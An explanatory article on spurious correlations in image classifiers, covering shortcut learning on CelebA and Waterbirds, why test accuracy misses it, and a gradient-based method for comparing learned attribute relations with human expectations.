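# Detecting spurious correlations in image classifiers by comparing learned and human-annotated attribute relations

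## Attributes, co-occurrence and why test accuracy can miss the fault

A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and a label that holds in the training data but that people do not want a classifier to rely on. Image classifiers pick up such links easily. Developers train a classifier by adjusting its internal numbers until its scores match the labels on a set of pictures, and a feature that merely accompanies the labelled thing can help produce that match as well as the thing itself. One way to detect the fault is to work out which labels the classifier treats as related and compare those relations with the ones people would expect.

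In *Examining CNN Representations With Respect To Dataset Bias*, Zhang, Wang and Zhu (2018) altered photographs of two faces by masking the mouth or pasting in a different one. The network's score for "wearing lipstick" hardly changed, so most of it must have come from elsewhere in the face. In *Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning*, Zhang and Zhu (2018) describe the same case as the network using eye features as a proxy for lipstick.

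Two faces are weak evidence, but a larger study supports the same conclusion. In *Attention IoU*, Serianni, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on celebrity faces and averaged their attention maps, which are heat maps of the image regions that most influence one output. The maps for "wearing lipstick" covered the eyes, eyebrows, nose and hair as well as the mouth, and nearly matched the maps for "male".

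Both groups used convolutional neural networks, which pass an image through a stack of layers. A convolutional layer slides small pattern detectors, called filters, across its input and computes how strongly each pattern appears at each position. Each of these numbers is an activation, and the grid of activations from one filter is a feature map. Early layers respond mostly to edges and other simple shapes, which later layers combine. An attribute is any property that an image can have a label for, such as "smiling" or "black hair", and the network outputs one number for each attribute. In the network of Zhang and colleagues, a number above zero means that the network predicts the attribute is present. The attribute being predicted is called the target. All the outputs are computed from the same activations, so the predictions for two attributes can depend on the same features.

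The faces came from MMLAB's *Large-scale CelebFaces Attributes (CelebA) Dataset*, the usual test dataset for this kind of work. It contains 202,599 images of 10,177 people, and each image is labelled for 40 yes-or-no attributes. The labels apply to the whole image, so they don't show where an attribute appears, such as lipstick on the mouth. Some labels are also wrong, as Wu, Bezold and colleagues found in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (2022).

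Zhang and colleagues also trained a network on scenes from the SUN Attribute database. Patterson, Xu and colleagues (2014) describe it in *The SUN Attribute Database* as 14,340 images from 707 kinds of scene, with 102 attributes such as materials, lighting and spatial layout. Three crowd workers labelled each image, according to Hays Lab's *SUN Attribute Database* (2011).

### What counts as spurious

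Researchers do not agree on what makes a correlation spurious. The loosest definition is statistical. In *UNMASK* (2026), which deals with text classifiers, an attribute A is spuriously correlated with a label Y whenever knowing A changes the odds of Y in the training data:

P(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P(Y = y)

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, take a strict view of spurious correlations in language. The word "amazing" predicts a favourable film review, but a competent reader knows that it also appears in sarcasm and after "not". They conclude that no single word should predict the label on its own, and that every correlation between a single word and the label is therefore spurious. They make this claim only for language. Applied to faces, it would make nearly every correlation spurious, including the one between red lips and lipstick.

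The causal definition is the older one, and most sciences use it. Bell and Wang (2024) explain in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* that two things are spuriously correlated when they vary together although neither causes the other, either by chance or because a third thing causes both. The test is to change one and see whether the other changes too. *Probing the Probes* (2025) gives a version closer to image features, in which a feature is spurious if it predicts a concept without being causally necessary for it. For example, eye make-up may predict lipstick, but removing the eye make-up does not remove the lipstick.

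A word can be spurious under one definition but not the other. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, uses the example "the pizza was amazing" and supposes that reviewers happen to like pizza, so that "pizza" and "amazing" both predict a good review. Both words are spurious under the statistical definition, but only "pizza" is spurious under the causal one, because "the movie was amazing" is still praise while "the pizza was greasy" is not.

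The disagreement can also go in the opposite direction. Suppose negated and plain sentences are equally common in good and bad reviews. Then neither the verb phrase nor the adjective alone predicts whether a review is good or bad, so the statistical test finds nothing wrong, but changing either one can reverse the verdict. Eisenstein concludes that statistical dependence is necessary but not sufficient for a spurious correlation in the causal sense, and that deciding which correlations are dangerous requires knowledge of the subject.

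In practice, researchers mostly judge whether a correlation is spurious by what the model is for. Bell and Wang analysed 65 papers and found four grounds for calling a correlation spurious: it is irrelevant to the task, it fails on new data, a human would not use it, or it does harm. None of these is the same as being non-causal. For example, tidal range and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon. Neither causes the other, but the link is stable, so a model that predicted tides from moonlight might do fairly well.

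*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) makes a similar point about birds. The water in the background is a spurious feature when the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds by their characteristics. When the task is to sort the same photographs by habitat, the water is the relevant feature and the bird's appearance is spurious.

An audit of a classifier therefore has to get its standard from people, because one can't be calculated from the images alone. This makes the purposive definition the natural choice here, although whether a correlation counts as spurious can then depend on who is asked.

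### Why a test set can share the fault

Developers normally test a classifier on images held back from training. Those images usually come from the same collection as the training images, so if lipstick appears with made-up eyes in the training images, it will in the test images as well.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) uses pictures of stars and moons to illustrate the difficulty. A classifier could separate them by shape, by the number of white pixels (moons are smaller) or by location, which happened to correlate with the type of object in this dataset. All three rules pass a test on images from the same source. A standard fully connected network trained on the pictures learned the location rule. Only a test that breaks the link between pixel count and object type, for instance by varying the objects' size at random, can expose a rule that counts pixels.

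Collecting more data in the same way does not help, and Gardner and colleagues show why with a short calculation. Suppose that a feature is equally common with positive and negative labels, but whoever assembles the dataset throws away a fraction r of the negative cases that have the feature. For every positive case, 1 − r negative cases remain. Among examples with the feature, the share of positives is then

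1 / (1 + (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

If the collector discards half of those negative cases, the share rises from one half to two thirds. A larger sample only makes the estimate of that share more precise, and a classifier that uses it will score higher on a test set collected in the same way.

Someone ranking the attributes by accuracy would have had no reason to examine "wearing lipstick" or "double chin". Zhang and colleagues report error rates of 8.1% and 4.5% for these attributes, below the average of 11.1% over all attributes. Yet by their measure, both were among the four attributes whose learned relations differed most from what people expected.

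To study the problem under control, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, so that in training 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land. In the test set each kind of bird is split evenly between the two backgrounds. (The labels are not perfect: three species marked as waterbirds should be landbirds, a fault that distorts some published scores, according to *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025).)

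Sagawa and colleagues reported worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy among groups of test images sharing the same combination of target and accompanying attribute, such as "waterbird on land". With ordinary training, it was far below average accuracy.

| Task | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Smallest group in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: waterbird or landbird | 97.3% | 60.0% | 56 of 4,795 images (waterbirds on land) |
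| CelebA: blond or dark hair | 94.8% | 41.1% | 1,387 of 162,770 images (blond men) |

The last column shows why average accuracy can be high even when a classifier fails on one group. Blond men make up less than 1% of the CelebA training images, so on a test set with the same mix, a classifier could get every one of them wrong and lose less than one percentage point of average accuracy. For Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues weighted the average to match the skewed training mix, so it is roughly the score that a test set from the same source would have given. Training accuracy did not reveal the problem either, since it was at least 99.9% even for the worst group. The harm grows with the skew. When Serianni and colleagues raised the share of birds on matching backgrounds from 50% to 100%, worst-group accuracy fell from 81% to 21%.

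The problem persists in larger models. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) tests models that link images with text on the CelebA hair task, and blond men are still typically the group these models classify worst. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026), the large pretrained models SAM3 and CLIP, with no further training, did worse than an ordinarily trained classifier on a test with misleading backgrounds. Several large models did well on a dog-breed test in the same study. The researchers attributed this partly to the many dog pictures in pretraining and partly to weaker ties between breed and background. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) concludes from earlier findings that scale alone does not solve the problem.

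Worst-group accuracy requires labels for the accompanying attribute, so somebody must already suspect that attribute. It also doesn't show why a classifier fails. Serianni and colleagues list several possible reasons for failure on landbirds over water. The classifier could be using the whole background, or an object in it such as a boat. It could also be using the bird correctly but failing because birds over water tend to be in flight and look smaller. Telling these apart requires looking at which features the network uses.

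### Four tables over the same pairs

We can picture four tables, each with the attributes down the side and across the top, so that every cell stands for a pair. CelebA's 40 attributes make 780 pairs.

| Table | What a cell holds | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Label correlations | How often the two labels occur on the same image | The dataset's annotations |
| Output correlations | How far the network's two predictions go together | Running the network on images |
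| Learned relations | How far the network uses the same features for both attributes | The network's activations and gradients, or attention maps |
| Expected relations | Whether the two should be positively related, negatively related or unrelated | People's judgement |

If the labels disagree with the expected relations, the dataset is skewed. In the SUN database, for example, "man-made" and "vegetation" occur together in many images, although Zhang and colleagues expected a negative relation. A mismatch like this is visible before training starts, but it is only a warning, because the network may not learn the correlation.

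A mismatch between labels and outputs means the network has strengthened or weakened a pattern in its data. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022) found that networks strengthened patterns mainly when a person's group was easier to recognise than the target class. *Directional Bias Amplification* (2021) adds that the accompanying attribute can influence the predicted target, or the reverse. When the researchers removed gender cues from images, gender had less effect on the predicted task, but the task had more effect on the predicted gender. An older measure that combined the two effects showed only an increase.

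The relations a network learns differ from those in the labels when the network relies on a feature more, or less, than its frequency would suggest. Zhang and colleagues deliberately skewed training sets and found that a small skew between "heavy makeup" and "pointy nose" changed the network's features a great deal, while a small skew between "male" and "oval face" changed them little. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) describes concepts that rarely appear with a class but that a network relies on heavily, and others that often appear with it but that the network does not use. Counting how often labels occur together therefore cannot replace auditing the network.

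A classifier's outputs can also differ from the relations it has learned. In Serianni and colleagues' classifiers, predictions of blond hair and of wavy hair correlated about equally with predictions of "male" (0.34 and 0.37, ignoring sign). But the attention maps for blond hair overlapped more with those for "male" (0.72, compared with 0.65 for wavy hair, on a scale from 0 to 1). Weakening the label correlation in training reduced the overlap for wavy hair but left it unchanged for blond hair, which suggests that some unlabelled feature ties blond hair to gender.

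A mismatch may also come from a flaw in the measurement. For example, eyeglasses correlated only weakly with "male" (0.26) but overlapped strongly with it (0.86). Further training runs indicated that the network used different features for the two attributes, but that these features were in the same part of the face.

A network's predictions are contradictory when they conflict with expected relations between attributes, for instance when it predicts both black hair and blond hair for one person. *Logical Consistency and Greater Descriptive Power for Facial Hair Attribute Learning* (2023) sets out three rules that predictions can break: some attributes exclude each other, some require another, and in some groups exactly one must hold. Ordinary accuracy does not measure whether predictions follow these rules, as *LogicNet* (2023) points out. Contradictions are easy to find without examining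 the network's internals, but they do not show which features produced them.

The method of Zhang and colleagues centres on comparing the relations a network has learned with those people expect. A mismatch can be a blind spot or a failure mode. In a blind spot, the network has not learned a relation that people expect. For example, the CelebA network had no positive link between "attractive" and "wearing earrings". In a failure mode, the network has learned a relation that people did not expect. If it treats two attributes as going together when they need not, it will probably err on images that have one without the other. The comparison needs no test set, since Zhang and colleagues extract the learned relations from the training images alone.

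## How training makes a classifier rely on accompanying features

Suppose a classifier has only two cues for "wearing lipstick". The mouth cue is the colour of the lips, which agrees with the label in 85% of the training images because some lipstick is pale and some labels are wrong. The face cue is everything else that tends to accompany lipstick, such as eye make-up and long hair, and it agrees with the label in 95% of the images. Half of the images are labelled "wearing lipstick", and among images with the same label, errors in the two cues are independent.

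The best rule gives each cue a weight equal to its log-odds, the natural logarithm of how many times the cue is right for each time it is wrong:

mouth: ln(0.85 / 0.15) ≈ 1.73

face: ln(0.95 / 0.05) ≈ 2.94

The classifier adds a cue's weight to the score if the cue indicates lipstick and subtracts it if the cue indicates no lipstick. It predicts lipstick if the total is above zero. Because the face cue's weight (2.94) is larger than the mouth cue's (1.73), the best rule gives the face cue's answer on every image. The mouth cue only changes the confidence. The answer has a 99% chance of being right if the two cues agree and a 77% chance if they disagree.

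This rule scores 95% on test images from the same source, 0% on images where the face cue is wrong, and 50% on a balanced test set in which the face cue is right half the time. Following the mouth cue alone would score 85% on all three. If the mouth cue were right in 97% of images, its weight would be 3.48, and the best rule would always follow the mouth cue.

A classifier can rely on the wrong feature even when nothing has gone wrong in training. Real networks are more complicated than a model that adds up cues, but that model describes some of them fairly well. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that a network's score for a Waterbirds picture is close to the sum of its scores for the bird and the background.

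The example also implies that the fault gets worse as the accompanying cue gets more reliable. Consistent with this, Serianni and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 81% to 21% as more of the training backgrounds matched the bird. Each figure is an average over 20 networks, all pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Even when every training background matched, accuracy stayed above the zero that the two-cue rule would give, presumably because the networks still made some use of the bird. Accuracy also varied more between networks in that case, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, compared with 2 when half the backgrounds matched.

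Relying on an accompanying feature can help a model predict the label even when the label depends only on the proper feature. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, proved this for linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of its inputs. In their setup, the label depends on the main object, such as a boat, plus some noise, while the background is only correlated with the boat. To measure reliance on the background, they replaced the boat with an unrelated object, kept the background, and calculated how much the output still varied with the original label.

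With plenty of data and no penalty on large weights, reliance on accompanying features averaged zero. Developers usually add such a penalty because it lowers the error on new images. It did so here too, up to a point, but under the assumptions of the analysis, the penalty with the lowest error lies in the range where reliance is above zero and still rising as the penalty grows. One kind of very wide network, with a random and fixed first layer, also provably behaves as if it had such a penalty even when nobody adds one. Removing the reliance can therefore make a classifier look worse on an ordinary test set.

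### Simple features and easily extracted ones

Several experiments suggest that a mouth cue that correctly predicts the label 97% of the time might not be enough to make the classifier use the mouth, so factors other than reliability may also matter.

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature as simple if a boundary with few straight pieces can use it to separate the classes. Colour is a simple feature for separating white swans from bears, though it fails on polar bears. Shape is a more complex feature that nearly always works.

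In the main image experiment, each input was two pictures stacked vertically, with a handwritten 0 or 1 on top and a car or truck below. A 0 always came with a car and a 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to predict the class. Four standard networks learned to use only the digit. Shuffling the vehicles among the test images had no effect on the predictions, while shuffling the digits reduced accuracy to chance. The vehicles could also be learned, since one of the four networks reached 95.4% accuracy when it had only them to learn from.

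In a second experiment, with artificial numerical data, the simple feature predicted the label 95% of the time, while each of the complex features predicted it perfectly. Under the log-odds rule, the complex features would get more weight, but the networks used only the simple feature and scored about 95%. When Shah and colleagues removed that feature, the same networks reached 100%.

All of this evidence comes from purpose-built data, and Shah and colleagues only conjecture that the effect is as extreme elsewhere. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) say that studies rely on semi-artificial data because there is no general definition of a "feature", and they define the term for networks with a single hidden layer. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that the bias can harm a group whose images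 are more complex for the network, even when the data are balanced and contain no obvious shortcut.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). They measured how much more a network relied on a feature than the best statistical rule would, so their measure excludes reliance that the data justify.

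In one test, each image contained a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the class. When the two colours were equally reliable, a ResNet-18 (a widely used 18-layer network) relied too much on whichever shape covered more pixels. It still relied too much on a large circle when the circle's colour was less reliable than the square's. Lips take up little of a face photograph, so size may also favour the face cue in the lipstick case, although the study did not test this.

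The result was similar with real photographs. Hermann and colleagues trained networks on Waterbirds images in which the bird was a 99% reliable cue. The bird therefore had a log-odds weight of 4.60, and the best rule would follow it over any less reliable background. But as the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds in front of the "wrong" background fell much faster than it would under that rule. This drop alone shows only that predictivity does not fully explain which cue a network relies on. More direct evidence is that accuracy rose again when they enlarged the bird, blanked out patches of the background or removed the background's colour.

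They also derived a condition for when the bias should occur. If aᵢ is the availability of feature i and μᵢ is a number that rises with its predictivity, a wide network with one layer of ReLU units (which output zero for any negative input) is biased towards the more available feature when

(a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂²)(a₁ − a₂) > 0

When two features are equally predictive, the more available one always has the advantage. A more available feature keeps this advantage even if it is less predictive, as long as its product aμ is larger. In the same analysis, purely linear networks show no bias toward more available features. The analysis assumes that images within a class hardly vary and approximates part of the ReLU calculation, so it shows how the bias can arise but not how large it is in practice. Availability may also help explain why Zhang and colleagues found that the size of a skew in the data poorly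 predicted how much the network's features changed.

### Gradients that fade once one cue fits

The order in which a network learns its features also matters. Training repeatedly computes a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the weight changes that would reduce the error. With cross-entropy, the usual error measure for classifiers, each image contributes to the gradient in proportion to one minus the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. That probability starts at about 0.5. Once the face cue alone produces a score of 2.94, the network assigns a probability of 0.95 to the correct label for an image on which the cue is right, and that image's contribution drops from 0.5 to 0.05.

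In the lipstick example, the total training signal for using the mouth then falls to about a fifth of its starting value. Half of the remaining signal comes from the one image in twenty where the face cue points to the wrong label. Because those few images keep contributing strongly, a simple weighted sum would still reach the right weights with enough training. A network is more likely to keep relying on the face if there are almost no such images, or if it can fit them without using the mouth.

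*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name "gradient starvation" for cases of this effect in which frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) illustrates it with two interlocking crescents of points on a plane. When no straight line could separate the crescents, a small network learned a curved boundary that used both the horizontal and the vertical position. When the researchers shifted the points just enough for a straight line to separate the crescents, the network used only the horizontal position. Longer training, a different optimiser, a different architecture and the common ways of penalising complexity did not restore the curved boundary.

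According to the accompanying theorem, strengthening the stronger of two features reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. The theorem covers two classes, two interacting features and networks so wide that they behave almost linearly. The proposed remedy, spectral decoupling, penalises large output scores instead of large weights, so that no single feature can drive the error to nearly zero alone. Starvation can help if new images share the dominant feature, because ignoring the weaker ones can prevent the network from fitting noise.

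Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) later linked the speed at which a network learns a feature to how common the feature is. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, they treat the training images as clusters and show that a linear network learns the direction of a larger cluster faster. In Waterbirds, the large clusters correspond to the background. They also found that availability in a ResNet-18 was higher for the labels the network had learned than for the true labels, on both Waterbirds and CelebA. This comparison is less independent than the theorem about linear networks, because they identified the learned labels by inspecting the network's predictions.

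### Memorising the exceptions

A large network can fit the images that contradict the face cue without learning anything about mouths, by memorising accidental details of each image that don't help with any other. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, argue that training favours the solution that needs the least memorising. With 1,000 images in the lipstick example, a rule based on the face cue leaves 50 exceptions to memorise, and one based on the mouth cue leaves 150. The mouth cue would leave fewer exceptions than the face cue only if it were right more than 95% of the time.

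They proved a version of this for a linear model with many extra noise inputs, which it can use to memorise training images. Gradient descent approaches the solution that fits every training image with the smallest weights. The squared size of the weights grows with the number of exceptions if the model uses the accompanying feature, and with the total number of training images if it uses a noisier proper feature. Using the accompanying feature therefore requires smaller weights when exceptions are rare.

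In the main experiment, networks of increasing width were trained to recognise blond hair in CelebA, with extra weight given to rare groups such as blond men. The narrowest network had a worst-group test error of 25.6%. In networks wide enough to fit every training image, this error rose above 60%, even though average error fell. Discarding images until all groups were equally large worked far better than reweighting. A large network trained on the remaining 3.4% of the data had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%.

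Larger networks did worse on the worst group when training gave extra weight to rare groups, but with ordinary training, small and large networks both did badly on it. Memorising therefore explains why the extra weighting fails in large networks better than it explains why classifiers rely on accompanying features in the first place. The effect of size also depends on the data. In simulations with equal groups, larger models did better on the worst group.

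The smallest-weight solution also has the largest margin, which is the gap between the boundary and the nearest training examples. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) uses this to identify when a classifier must rely on a spurious feature. It compares the weights needed to fit all the images using proper features with those needed to fit only the exceptions, the images whose spurious feature doesn't match their label. The largest-margin classifier has to put substantial weight on the spurious feature if fitting the exceptions takes much smaller weights than fitting the whole set, but puts little weight there if the two are almost equal.

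Puli and colleagues argued in 2023 that this tendency towards large margins is a main cause of shortcut learning. Lim and colleagues reply that it can't be the only one. They studied training with squared error, which does not push towards an ever larger margin. When the clusters lie in unrelated directions, the weight on a cluster's direction has the magnitude

πm / (V + πm²)

where π is the cluster's share of the images, m is its distance from the origin and V is the average scatter of images within clusters. Take two clusters with 45% of the images each and two with 5% each, all with m = 1. If V is 0.25, the weights are 0.64 for the large clusters and 0.17 for the small ones. If V is only 0.0025, they are 0.99 and 0.95. The imbalance in the data therefore affects the boundary much more when images within a cluster vary, as real photographs do. The earlier proof that linear networks are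 unbiased assumed very little variation, so the two results do not contradict each other.

Lim and colleagues also show that strong spectral decoupling moves the decision boundary towards the one learned with squared error, which still tilts towards the shortcut. This weakens the case for spectral decoupling as a remedy, at least in linear networks and the small artificial examples where they tested it.

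### Labels that do not say where the attribute is

Because the labels apply to whole images, training doesn't require the network to look for lipstick on the mouth. The network can use any region that helps predict the label. Singh, Mahajan and colleagues make this argument about everyday objects in *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*. In COCO-Stuff, a collection of labelled scenes, 2,209 images show skis with a person and only 29 show skis without one, so a network can do well on "ski" by detecting people.

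They chose the 20 categories whose predictions depended most on a companion object and tested each category with and without its companion. They scored the classifier by mean average precision, which is high when it ranks images containing the object above those without it. They ran similar tests on clothing and animal attributes, using recall (the share of true cases found) for clothing.

| Dataset | Score | With the usual companion | Without it |
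|---|---|---|---|
| COCO-Stuff objects | Mean average precision | 66.2 | 24.5 |
| DeepFashion clothing attributes | Recall in the top three guesses | 17.8 | 4.9 |
| Animals with Attributes | Mean average precision | 72.2 | 19.4 |

These gaps overstate how much the networks rely on context. Singh and colleagues selected the worst categories, and average precision tends to be lower when there are fewer examples to find. Objects can also look different when they appear without the things that usually accompany them, as with skateboards, which appear from more varied angles when there is no rider. Some failures also involved poor lighting or very small objects.

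Retraining gives a better idea of how much context matters. Singh and colleagues first penalised overlap between the attention maps for an object and its companion, which raised the score for objects without their companions from 24.5 to 26.4. In a second method, they reserved half of the network's final features for learning from objects that appeared alone. That score then reached 28.8, with almost no loss on the usual scenes, and the gains for skis and skateboards were 24.2 and 19.5 points. Context clearly matters a great deal for some objects, but most of the average gap between scenes with and without companions remained.

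None of the comparisons included a network trained with outlines or boxes around the objects, so the experiments show that networks depend on context but not how much the lack of location labels contributes. Such labels would not resolve every case. Attention maps for a person and a shirt necessarily overlap, and Singh and colleagues did not apply the map method to attributes because many have no clear boundaries.

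### Features that are present but barely used

Kirichenko and colleagues found that a network that relies on backgrounds can still have learned what birds look like. They trained networks on versions of Waterbirds that varied in how often the background matched the bird, then tested them on the usual pictures and on the same birds against plain grey.

| Training images | Worst-group accuracy, usual pictures | Worst-group accuracy, birds on grey |
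|---|---|---|
| Background matches in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

With the background removed, even the network that had never seen a mismatched bird in this training was correct about 94% of the time. A network trained without backgrounds (last row) had a worst-group accuracy of 75.2% on the usual pictures, about the same as one trained on strongly skewed data, so low worst-group accuracy does not by itself prove that a network learned to use the background as a cue.

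In these networks, the last layer weights the features from the earlier layers to produce the scores. Kirichenko and colleagues kept the features and trained a new last layer on a small set of images in which all groups were equally common. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA hair colour, while average accuracy fell by about four percentage points on each. The features needed for the worst group were already in the network, but the old last layer had given them too little weight.

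The networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, which might have supplied the bird features, so Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on stacked pictures like those of Shah and colleagues. When the simple top half matched the class in 95% or 99% of training images, a new last layer could classify the complex half almost as well as a network trained on that half alone. At 100%, the original networks got every image in the worst group wrong. A new last layer could still classify the complex half when that half showed digits or clothes, but it did much less well with cars and trucks. The extreme result of Shah and colleagues seems to need both a perfect correlation and a large difference in difficulty between the halves.

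An audit therefore has to establish how much each feature affects the lipstick score, not just find lipstick features somewhere in the network.

Follow-up work has supported the finding about features but found limits to retraining the last layer. Kirichenko and colleagues report that Izmailov and colleagues (2022) found the features from ordinary training highly competitive with those from methods designed to protect the worst group. They add that Qiu and colleagues (2023) removed the need for a balanced set by giving more weight to held-out images with high error. In Kirichenko and colleagues' own tests on ImageNet, a new last layer raised the share of decisions based on shape rather than texture from 21.4% to 34.0%, while training the whole network on images stripped of texture raised it to 81.4%. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness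 to Spurious Correlations?*, applied last-layer retraining to medical data and found that it can improve accuracy for the worst group but leaves the classifier susceptible to spurious correlations.

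## Extracting attribute relations from a network's gradients

Zhang and colleagues use gradients to measure how much each feature affects an attribute's score. Each gradient is the rate at which the score changes as one activation changes. The weights stay fixed, unlike in training, where gradients are used to adjust them.

The extraction takes a trained network with one output per attribute, its training images, and a chosen layer. For each pair of attributes, it computes a number between −1 and 1 on every image used for that pair.

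### Writing a score as a weighted sum

Let x be the list of activations in the chosen layer for one image, and let Y be the score for one attribute. The method writes the score as

Y = νᵀx + β

Here each weight in ν is the gradient of Y with respect to one activation. Back-propagation computes these gradients by multiplying rates of change layer by layer, from the output down to the chosen layer. The product νᵀx multiplies each activation by its weight and adds the results, and β is the rest of the score.

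A simple layer might have only three units, which respond to the mouth, the eye and the hair. On one photograph their activations are 1.5, 2 and 1. If the weights for "smiling" are (0.8, 0.1, 0) and the bias β is −1, the score is 1.2 + 0.2 + 0 − 1 = 0.4. That is above zero, so the network predicts a smile.

A deep network can reduce to a weighted sum because each ReLU either passes its input on unchanged or outputs zero. For a given image, each ReLU's on-or-off state is fixed, and the remaining steps are weighted sums. *LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) proves that networks built from such parts satisfy the formula exactly, with β equal to the total contribution of the constants that the layers add. The same weights hold for nearby images that leave every ReLU in the same state, but a different photograph generally has different weights.

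Zhang and colleagues used AlexNet, an eight-layer network that does not quite meet this condition. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012), which introduced AlexNet, describes a normalisation step after each of the first two layers. This step rescales each activation according to the activations of neighbouring filters. If Zhang and colleagues kept it, the weighted sum only approximates how the score responds to even a small change in x.

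### A mask for each attribute

AlexNet's first layer has 290,400 units in the original design, where a unit is one filter at one position. To keep only the units that matter for an attribute, the method multiplies the weights by a mask ρ (rho), which is a list of zeros and ones:

Y ≈ vᵀx + β, where v = ρ ∘ ν

The symbol ∘ means item-by-item multiplication. The weights ν change from image to image, but each attribute has a single mask for all images. The method looks for the mask that minimises

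average over images of (vᵀx + β − Y)² + λ‖ρ‖₁

The first term is the error that masking introduces. The second is the number of units kept, multiplied by a weight λ (lambda). It resembles the penalty in Lasso, a standard way of choosing a few useful inputs for a weighted sum. Zhang and colleagues use a greedy search, which makes the best available choice at each step instead of trying every combination.

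Because the unmasked formula reproduces the score exactly on each image, the error is the square of the dropped units' total contribution. In the photograph above, the eye unit contributes 0.2 to the smiling score, so dropping it adds 0.04 to the error. If λ is 0.05 and the other images are similar, the mask drops the eye unit. In a faulty network with smiling weights (0.4, 0.7, 0), the eye unit contributes 1.4 for the same photograph, so dropping it would add 1.96 to the error, and the mask keeps it.

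The mask therefore removes units that contribute little to the score. It could also remove two units that matter but whose contributions cancel on every image, although a greedy search that drops one unit at a time is less likely to do this. Zhang and colleagues describe λ only as a constant, but if it is high, the masks drop features that two attributes share only weakly, and the attributes look less related than they are.

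### The cosine between two attributes

The relation between attributes i and j on one image is the cosine of the angle between their masked weights:

cos(vᵢ, vⱼ) = vᵢᵀvⱼ / (‖vᵢ‖ ‖vⱼ‖)

The bars stand for the length of a vector. A value near 1 means the same activations push both scores in the same direction, a value near −1 means they push the scores in opposite directions, and a value near 0 means the scores depend on largely separate activations. The table gives weights for the mouth, eye and hair units, in that order, before any masking.

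| Network | Smiling | Black hair | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly uses the mouth for smiling and the hair for black hair | (0.8, 0.1, 0) | (0, 0.1, 0.8) | 0.02 |
| Leans on the eye for both | (0.4, 0.7, 0) | (0, 0.7, 0.4) | 0.75 |

All four vectors have a squared length of 0.65. In the first network, the attributes share only the small eye weights, so the cosine is 0.1 × 0.1 / 0.65, or about 0.02. In the second, it is 0.7 × 0.7 / 0.65, or about 0.75. If the second network's eye weight for black hair were −0.7, the cosine would be about −0.75.

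Ross, Pan and colleagues (2019) explain in *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models* that the cosine between two scores' gradients equals the correlation between the changes in those scores when tiny random amounts are added to all the inputs. They compared separate models trained on the same task, mostly using small datasets of numerical measurements. The average squared cosine was often close to the correlation between the models' errors, which suggests that it reflects the models' real behaviour, at least in that setting.

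Zhang and colleagues compute the cosine on every training image that has at least one of the two attributes. They leave out the rest because they found that the network represents an attribute mainly by patterns common to the images that have it. For smiling and black hair, for example, they would leave out an image of an unsmiling blond person. Each image needs only forty gradients, one for each CelebA attribute, to cover all 780 pairs.

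The overall relation is the whole distribution of these cosines, which is then compared with the relation people expect. The average alone could mislead, because it would be zero if every cosine were zero, but also if half were 0.5 and half were −0.5.

### Why the first layer

Zhang and colleagues traced the patterns through AlexNet's five convolutional layers and used the first layer, where they are best localised. In the original design, each first-layer filter covers 11 × 11 pixels of a 224 × 224 image and produces a grid of 55 × 55 activations. By the fifth layer, the grid is 13 × 13.

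The disadvantage is that first-layer filters detect little more than edges and patches of colour, which in themselves have nothing to do with smiling. Zhang and colleagues reason that the edges of a smile and the edges of black hair should at least be in different places, so the method can use position to tell the attributes apart. This requires the mouth to fall on roughly the same units in every picture. They cropped the CelebA photographs to the face, which roughly aligns the features, though the angle of the head still varies.

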